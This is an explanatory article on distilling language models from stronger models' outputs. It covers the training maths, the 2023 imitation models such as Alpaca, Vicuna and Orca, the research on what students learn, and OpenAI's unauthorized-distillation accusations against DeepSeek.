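# Distillation from frontier model outputs as a route to capability without matching compute

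## What distillation is and how it could stand in for compute

Distillation is the training of one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the teacher can also belong to another company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests and receive answers without having the model itself. The answers are ordinary text, and customers can train their own models on them. American laboratories and officials accuse several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, against the sellers' terms, to make up for a shortage of advanced chips. How much these companies gain is in dispute, and depends partly on what a student can learn from a teacher's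 text and who pays for the computing.

### The stages of training and where the compute goes

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers run trillions of tokens through the model. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

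A pre-trained model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant, so developers next use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce chosen examples of good responses. This takes far less data than pre-training. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the fine-tuning set for the institute's Olmo 3 model is 20 billion tokens. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, and is rewarded for success, which makes similar attempts more likely in future.

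Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of compute (computing work, measured in operations, or FLOP) for each thing the model learns. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives rough estimates of how much information training provides. For most of pre-training, each token offers the model about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail task offers at most 1 bit, and only after the model finishes its attempt, which might take 10,000 tokens for a hard math problem or a million for a long software task. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Ord also grants that knowing whether a solution works may be worth more than knowing how an internet comment was worded, but the gap is still wide enough to explain why trial and error takes so much compute.

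The training run that produces a finished model accounts for a small part of a developer's compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs made up 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 percent at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. These shares are in dollars, not operations, and the margins of error are wide. Epoch AI, a research group, puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for running models for users. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

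### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, and wanted to compress large models into ones that were easier to deploy. Their method uses the information in the probabilities that a trained model, the teacher, assigns to wrong answers. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to make that mistake than to mistake the car for a carrot. The teacher's full list of probabilities includes this information, which is missing from the plain label "BMW".

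The trouble is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and the informative remainder is too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues' remedy was to soften the probabilities. A model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each option i, then converts the scores to probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution while keeping the order of the options. Suppose a teacher has to continue "The cat slept on the ..." and only three words are possible. The teacher scores them 6, 3 and 0. The student, early in training, scores them 3, 0 and 3.

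| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 95.0% | 66.5% | 42.2% |
| rug | 4.7% | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| moon | 0.2% | 9.0% | 42.2% |

Training reduces the cross-entropy between the two softened distributions, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. Here it stands at 1.11, and it would fall to 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The push on each of the student's scores is proportional to the gap between the two probabilities, so "sofa" and "rug" go up and "moon" comes down. When the correct answer y is known, Hinton and colleagues added a second term for it:

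Loss = T² × cross-entropy(p, q at temperature T) + λ × cross-entropy(y, q at temperature 1)

A small weight λ on the second term gave the best results. The factor T² compensates for softening, which scales the first term's gradient by about 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the relative weight of the two terms.

On a test set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs, it made 74. A speech recognition experiment is more directly relevant to cost, because the student needed much less data than its teacher. A network trained on plain labels for 3 percent of the data classified 44.5 percent of sound frames correctly. With soft targets from a teacher that had seen all the data, a network trained on the same 3 percent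 reached 57.0 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for a network trained on the full data set.

### Learning from text alone

An outside customer usually cannot do any of this because, as Lambert points out in Interconnects, commercial APIs do not expose the information that the original technique needs. The APIs return text, and the student learns from it by next-token prediction, as in pre-training, with the teacher's answer in place of text from the internet. For a request x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ ... yₜ₋₁), where q is the probability the student gives to each token of the answer. The lower those probabilities are, the higher the loss.

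In the cat example, when an answer ends in "sofa", training treats "sofa" as right and both other words as equally wrong, so it makes "rug" less likely along with "moon". The student would learn that "rug" is a reasonable choice only by seeing many answers, about one in twenty of which would end that way. Text provides less information per example, and the buyer compensates by using more examples.

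The teacher's text alone can still be a good training signal. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had a large translation model translate its entire training set, kept the top-scoring output for each sentence, and trained a small model on the results as if people had written them. For German and English, each of these outputs accounted on average for only 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability. Yet students trained on whole translations beat students trained on word-by-word probabilities in that language pair, and did about as well for Thai and English. Translation is a far narrower job than a general assistant's, but the experiment shows that a student can learn a lot from a teacher without seeing its probabilities.

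Training on a teacher's text also has a weakness in long answers. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it soon reaches situations its training didn't cover, and its errors compound. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the start-up Thinking Machines compares this kind of training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. The remedy is to train the student on its own answers, scoring each token by the probability the teacher assigns to it. This again requires the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a company distilling its own model, or an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), much better than a customer who receives only text.

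### Four uses of a teacher's outputs

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the government to act against Chinese distillation. Its paper *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes four ways to use a stronger model. The simplest is to collect its answers for a weaker model to imitate. A developer whose model writes poor database queries might send the stronger model thousands of requests like "list the customers who ordered twice in March", keep the queries that run correctly, and fine-tune its own model on those requests and queries. The choice of requests determines which skill the weaker model learns.

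For hard problems, reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, are more useful training data than final answers alone. If a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes, the answer "11:05" shows little of the method. A trace that first adds 20 minutes to reach 10:00, then the remaining 65, gives the student model a procedure to copy. This is one reason many American developers now hide their models' traces.

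A strong model can also clean training data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes using an earlier Qwen model to remove questions whose answers were hard to verify and questions that model could already answer without reasoning. The only output used may be a single word, "keep" or "discard", and none of the teacher's prose reaches the student. Lambert thinks most distillation is unglamorous work like this, using a great many tokens for processing to obtain a few good ones.

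Finally, the teacher can act as a grader in reinforcement learning. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt, and the score becomes the reward. A simple program can check a sum, but CNAS notes that it takes a highly capable model to judge whether a whole codebase has been converted to another programming language with every feature intact.

### What the student's developer saves

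Distillation first saves compute on the search for good behavior. The teacher's owner has already run the failed experiments and the unsuccessful reinforcement learning attempts, so the student's developer can start from the successes. The Qwen team measured something close to this saving on a small model that scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a competition math exam. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while distillation from a larger Qwen model raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. The conditions were about as favorable as possible, since Alibaba owned the teacher and could use its full output probabilities. The 1,800 hours also exclude the time spent training the teacher. A developer who can only buy a teacher's text should expect a smaller advantage.

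The second saving is on chips, because the teacher's answers are computed on its owner's hardware. Thinking Machines calculated the compute for an 8-billion-parameter student trained on 400,000 prompts with written answers. Generating the answers took 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and training the student on them took 3.8 × 10²⁰. If the answers had come through an API, roughly 70 percent of the computation would have run on the provider's hardware. The developer would still pay for that computation, but some developers are shorter of chips than of money.

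American export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls aim to limit the computing power that Chinese developers, and through them the Chinese military and security services, can use for AI.

For a company in that position, Lambert argues, API access is one of the few ways left to turn money into more compute, and it is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. He adds that it also appeals to organizations outside China. An API bills by use, which avoids the large upfront commitment of a research cluster. The Allen Institute itself relied on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits to generate data for Olmo 3.

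### What it does not supply

The student needs a pre-trained base, and pre-training takes most of the compute that goes into a finished model. DeepSeek pre-trained the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* on 32 trillion tokens, with 13 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 6,000 times what Thinking Machines' somewhat smaller student needed for its fine-tuning. The base also limits how much the student can learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says it would be quite surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability.

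The developer must also supply most of the compute for reinforcement learning. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. An outside teacher can only grade them. Imitation also has diminishing returns. Thinking Machines' student reached 60 percent on the math exam after 400,000 prompts, and the company estimated that reaching 70 percent would take about 2 million. Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Once the model is finished, its owner also needs chips to run it for users.

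### Ordinary and unauthorized distillation

These methods all have legitimate uses. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post that accused three Chinese laboratories, Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says that frontier laboratories routinely apply it to their own models. OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, found a newer use spreading among developers, in which the teachers are often no larger than the student. For instance, DeepSeek trains separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distills them into a single model. Nvidia does the same with more than ten specialists.

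Unauthorized distillation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules. Anthropic calls such cases "distillation attacks". CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. The training procedure, including the loss function, can be the same whether or not the distillation is authorized, so one cannot tell from a finished model's abilities alone whether its developer had permission.

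## Open models trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023

In the spring of 2023, university researchers made the first widely noticed attempts to copy a commercial chatbot by training models on its answers. Few capable pre-trained models were available to build on until February 24, when Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Within a week someone leaked the parameters, and anybody could download and train them. LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation, both of which ChatGPT, then three months old, could do.

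### Alpaca and Vicuna

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford published *Alpaca* on March 13. They began with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, and had it write new instructions and answer them. Generating the resulting 52,000 examples through OpenAI's API cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

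The result surprised the Stanford group, who warned that their test was small. They noticed that Alpaca stated falsehoods more often than its teacher. For example, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. The group restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

Vicuna followed on March 30, from a team of students and professors at Berkeley and four other universities. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how the team collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, without querying ChatGPT itself. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on these conversations took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. That is under 200 processor-hours, compared with 135,000 for pre-training the base model.

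To test Vicuna, the team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, generate questions in eight categories and picked ten from each. GPT-4 also scored each answer out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, so the team announced "90%* ChatGPT quality". In a note for the asterisk, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They also said that GPT-4 was not very good at judging math and code.

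In April a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors. He cited Alpaca, Vicuna and a similar model from Berkeley, Koala. He wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said that they disagreed with it.

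### The Berkeley tests

Later that month, a Berkeley group that included Koala's makers reported much more thorough tests and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. The full set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

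At first the students looked excellent to human raters. The researchers showed 71 crowd workers unlabeled pairs of answers to 255 new requests, with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a student. The workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The requests excluded programming tasks because crowd workers could not judge those reliably.

Results were different on tests with known right answers. The group used MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions, such as who sang a particular song). Training on ChatGPT's conversations did not raise accuracy on any of them, and sometimes lowered it. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31 percent, the results were as follows:

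| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

The narrow data set worked far better than the broad one and took the larger student most of the way to ChatGPT's score. Imitating ChatGPT on one kind of task was therefore feasible, even though imitating it as a whole was not. Few of the test questions can have been among the 6,000 used for training, so most of the gain probably came from learning to give brief answers using information LLaMA already contained.

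As more conversations were added to the training data, the raters' scores soon leveled off, and benchmark results stayed flat or fell. A larger base model improved both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models, and that imitators posed little threat to a company with a strong base model of its own.

The study also measured how closely the students imitated ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, LLaMA did so 13 percent of the time before training on ChatGPT's answers and 81 percent of the time after training on 150 million tokens of them. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 percent of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 percent, the same as ChatGPT's. One student, asked how one machine learning algorithm improves on another, wrote an overview, a list of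 differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

Vicuna's makers found a similar split in further tests of their model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 rated conversation out of 10, giving LLaMA 13B 2.61, Vicuna 6.39 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, 7.94. On MMLU the three scored 47.0, 52.1 and 70.0 percent. Vicuna closed about 70 percent of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 in judged conversation and 22 percent on the exam questions. The 22 percent is still better than the Berkeley group's finding of no gain, and Vicuna's makers reported that MMLU scores rose with the amount of conversation data.

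### Why style is easier to copy than facts

The outcome follows from how fine-tuning works. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the example question "Where is Benedict located?" The answer is Hubbard County, Minnesota, but Google's PaLM 2 base model never produced it in repeated attempts, giving Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas instead.

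Suppose a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answer, "Benedict is a small community in Hubbard County, Minnesota." Thousands of other answers in the data set also name the subject and then define it in the same confident tone, so they all train the student to write in this form, while perhaps only one example trains it to write "Hubbard". The student soon learns to answer questions about small towns with a confident sentence that names a county, whether or not it has learned the right one. If nobody asked the teacher about Benedict, the data contain nothing about the place, and the student can only guess the county.

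With enough repetition, a student model memorizes new facts, but this can make it worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2 on facts it could not already recall until it had learned every one. It then correctly answered 55.8 percent of other questions of a kind the base model had reliably answered correctly, compared with 98.4 percent after equally long training on familiar facts. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

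*LIMA* (2023), published the same month as the Berkeley study, hypothesized that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use. Gudibande and colleagues took much the same view and pointed out that imitation data might be a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data. If the hypothesis were wholly right, distillation would be a way to finish a model with little compute, but it would be of little use to a developer who lacked the compute to train a good base model.

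### Orca and training on explanations

*Orca*, published by Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft in June 2023, argued that earlier student models had learned from short answers that showed little of the teacher's reasoning. The team took questions from FLAN, a large public collection of language tasks, and added instructions, such as asking the teacher to think step by step and justify its answer. They collected 5 million explained answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, then trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA first on ChatGPT's answers and then on GPT-4's.

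Orca came close to ChatGPT on tests with right answers, which earlier student models had not done. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7 percent, compared with 48.9 for ChatGPT, 67.4 for GPT-4 and 23.3 for Vicuna, which had the same base model as Orca. On AGIEval, a collection of entrance and professional exams, Orca scored 41.7 percent, compared with 47.2 for ChatGPT and 29.3 for Vicuna.

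Orca's results don't establish that the explanations made the difference, because it also had more than 80 times as many examples as Vicuna, and FLAN's tasks resemble the benchmarks more than casual conversations do. The Berkeley group had said that broad imitation might work with an enormous and more varied data set. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) better isolated the effect of explanations by training the same 7-billion-parameter student twice on a teacher's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, once with the teacher's working and once without. The student solved 67.8 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when trained with the working and 31.4 percent when trained without it. Some of that difference may arise because a student trained on bare answers stops writing out its own working. Removing the working made no difference to programming, probably because a program already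 spells out its steps.

### What later work changed

Even in 2023, broad imitation sometimes improved problem solving, contrary to the claim that it doesn't help. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) found that training on ShareGPT conversations raised LLaMA 13B's score on grade-school math from 14.5 to 27.0 percent, while training on Alpaca's much shorter answers lowered it to 9.5 percent. Results from training on reasoning traces later overturned the claim. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that a student model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on traces from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scored 84.9 percent on MATH-500.

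Reasoning traces seem to work mainly by teaching a student model how to go about solving a problem. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), students trained only on traces that ended in wrong answers reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of students trained on correct traces on math tests. The 2023 distinction between copying style and copying ability therefore needs adjusting, because breaking a problem into parts and working through them in order is a matter of form, but it produces more right answers, while an authoritative tone does not.

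Researchers disagree about how much distillation extends what a student model can do. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that a student that learned only reasoning patterns improved from 60 to 68 percent on MATH-500, but that the range of problems it could solve at all did not grow. By this account, a student needs new knowledge from the teacher to widen that range. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found a larger effect in an artificial setting, where random tables of digits stood in for facts and the skill was to combine table entries in a branching order. Students of a teacher with that skill solved 79 percent of problems with structures new to them, compared with under 1 percent for a control group.

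Facts remain hard to pass on. When Tang and Yang's teacher had learned extra tables, its students could answer only 13 percent of questions about them. Their method requires the teacher's probabilities and largely ignores answers to which the student assigns very low probability. When they switched to a loss closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning on text, the students learned many more of the facts. So distillation can transfer a fact, but the developer has to ask about it, and there are far too many to ask about individually. Well-formed reasoning can also hide factual mistakes. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a student trained on a stronger model's medical reasoning chose more correct answers than before, but the rate of factual errors in its reasoning rose by about 16 to 20 percentage points for most kinds of step.

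Later studies also support the warning about judging models by impressions. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of a model on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 math examples. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, preferred the chat-trained copy's answers to math problems in 84 percent of comparisons, although that copy got 14.7 percent of the problems right, compared with 46.5 percent for the math-trained copy. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a newer model on 15,000 of Alpaca's own examples. A judge model preferred its answers 50.5 percent of the time, up from 38.8 percent, while its accuracy on facts outside the training data fell 7.4 points from its peak. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier probabilities reduced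 that drop to 1.7 points.

The Berkeley group's advice about base models has held up best. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data, which included answers from OpenAI's models. LLaMA reached 25 percent on grade-school math, and LLaMA-2, which Meta had pre-trained on twice as many tokens, reached 37 percent. *LIMO* (2025) found the same pattern with reasoning examples and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen of the same size, the newer of which had better pre-training data. Fine-tuning Alpaca cost less than $100 because Meta had already paid for the pre-training.

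## OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek

Since January 2025, OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that began inside the hedge fund High-Flyer, of unauthorized distillation. OpenAI has not published the account records behind the accusation, and DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. DeepSeek pre-trained its own base model, whereas the makers of Alpaca and Vicuna built on Meta's and said openly that they had used answers from OpenAI's models.

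### The reported cost of V3 and R1

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model with test scores close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put its training cost at $5.576 million. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, built from the same base model and trained to reason step by step before answering. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on the AIME 2024 math exam, compared with 79.2 percent for o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in full only in December.

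Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek seemed to have made it for a small fraction of what American companies spent. On January 27, 2025, technology stocks tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in value, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). DeepSeek's cost figures assume that one Nvidia H800 processor rents for $2 an hour, and the company did not publish the figures for R1 until September 2025.

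| Training | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The V3 figures leave out earlier research and experiments, which can cost far more than the final training run, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. Comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with an American company's whole budget was therefore a mistake. It is fairer to compare it with the cost of training rival models, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at tens of millions of dollars, still far more than DeepSeek's figure.

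DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million processor-hours for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million, using standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the compute it needs.

Some critics nevertheless attribute the low cost to distillation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security institute, argues in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that DeepSeek may have relied on Western models instead of its own hardware. But distillation could have saved few of the reported hours, because pre-training took 91 percent of them and DeepSeek had to run all 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's training text through its own processors, whoever had written them. If distillation saved DeepSeek money, it probably did so mostly on the experiments and failed attempts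 that the figures omit.

### The allegations of January 2025

The earliest evidence came from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in the fall of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw individuals extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed these individuals might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg's sources said the activity could have violated OpenAI's terms or been a way around its limits on how much data a customer could obtain. Bloomberg did not report the volume of data, exact dates or examples of the requests.

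On January 28 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, understood him to mean evidence held by OpenAI. If so, Sacks was endorsing OpenAI's claim without a separate finding of his own.

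OpenAI was more cautious than Sacks. In a statement printed in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), it said it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more. It went further with the Financial Times, saying it had seen evidence of distillation. It spoke to Nolan only about Chinese companies in general, adding that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had closed the accounts responsible. It declined to give her details about DeepSeek.

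OpenAI sells distillation to customers as a service and did not object to the practice itself. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the issue arises "when you take it out of the platform" to create your own model, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Alleges DeepSeek Used Its Models for AI Training* (2025). DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions.

### DeepSeek's account of R1

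By DeepSeek's account, R1's reasoning needed no outside teacher. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers describe how they started from V3-Base, the pre-trained model underneath V3, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. At each step R1-Zero attempted 32 problems, 16 times each. A program rewarded attempts that reached the correct answer and attempts that kept to the required format. The weight of each attempt in training depended on how its reward compared with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

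Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, a correct answer earns 1, and every attempt has the right format, so the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. This requires no examples of good reasoning. But if all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the base model must already be able to solve some of the problems. DeepSeek says that V3-Base's math and programming training data contained a great deal of worked reasoning.

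Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek took R1-Zero's correct solutions to thousands of problems, had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the results. After a round of reinforcement learning, it used the improved model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set, and finished with more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek names only its own models as sources of these examples.

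In September 2025 Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). In its supplementary material, DeepSeek wrote that V3-Base had trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". V3-Base might therefore have picked up knowledge from other models indirectly. DeepSeek said that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pre-training. According to Scientific American, it also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

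DeepSeek supported its case with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a preview of o1, the following month, so o1's answers cannot have been in the Alibaba model's training data. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve reasoning without help from o1. The experiment is weaker evidence about R1, whose score was more than three times as high, and it does not rule out help from GPT-4, which had been available since March 2023.

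Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be 100 percent sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought it probably had no need to, because other laboratories had obtained very good results with pure reinforcement learning. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Replications can show that DeepSeek's method works, but confirming that it used nothing else would require its training data. DeepSeek has released R1's parameters but not the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on Springer Nature's website, criticizes this omission.

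The denial is also limited to reasoning examples and pre-training. It doesn't cover the 200,000 other examples, some of which DeepSeek took from V3's fine-tuning set, or the use of another company's model to filter training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes another statement, in which DeepSeek says it obtains proprietary data from outside suppliers under contract. A supplier could have used ChatGPT to help write its examples without telling DeepSeek.

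### Could R1 have copied o1?

o1 was the obvious teacher to suspect because it was the leading reasoning model of late 2024. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces and sent API customers only the final answer, so DeepSeek cannot have copied R1's long traces from o1's API output. R1's traces averaged 8,793 tokens on a set of competition problems.

That rules out the simplest version of the accusation. Nolan suggests that o1's visible answers, which also proceed step by step, could have been enough to help train a rival. Like textbook solutions, these answers present the route that worked and leave out the false starts and second thoughts that fill much of a trace. A developer could still fine-tune a student on them. For a problem with no published solution, the developer could also use o1's final answer, such as "204", as the answer key in reinforcement learning and let the student find its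 own way to it. DeepSeek would have had little need for o1's answer keys in mathematics, because it says it took its math problems only from competitions held before 2023, whose answers are generally public.

Indirect copying from o1 through the web is also unlikely. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's data, two months before the o1 preview, so the web pages in it could have contained answers from GPT-4 but not from o1. R1-Zero also mixes languages, which fits DeepSeek's account better than it fits copying, since a model that had learned from o1's polished answers would probably have written more cleanly.

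These points concern reasoning, which made R1 famous. They have no bearing on whether DeepSeek used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to teach V3 ordinary conversation or to improve its data.

### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI repeated its accusation a year later, telling the House Select Committee on China in a letter dated February 12, 2026 that DeepSeek was engaged in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (2026), OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions using "obfuscated third-party routers", intermediaries that forward a customer's requests so that OpenAI sees the intermediary's account and address rather than the customer's. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from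 American models for distillation.

A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times adds that the finding about routers came from an internal review, and that OpenAI also described networks of unauthorized resellers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that OpenAI said other Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for distillation.

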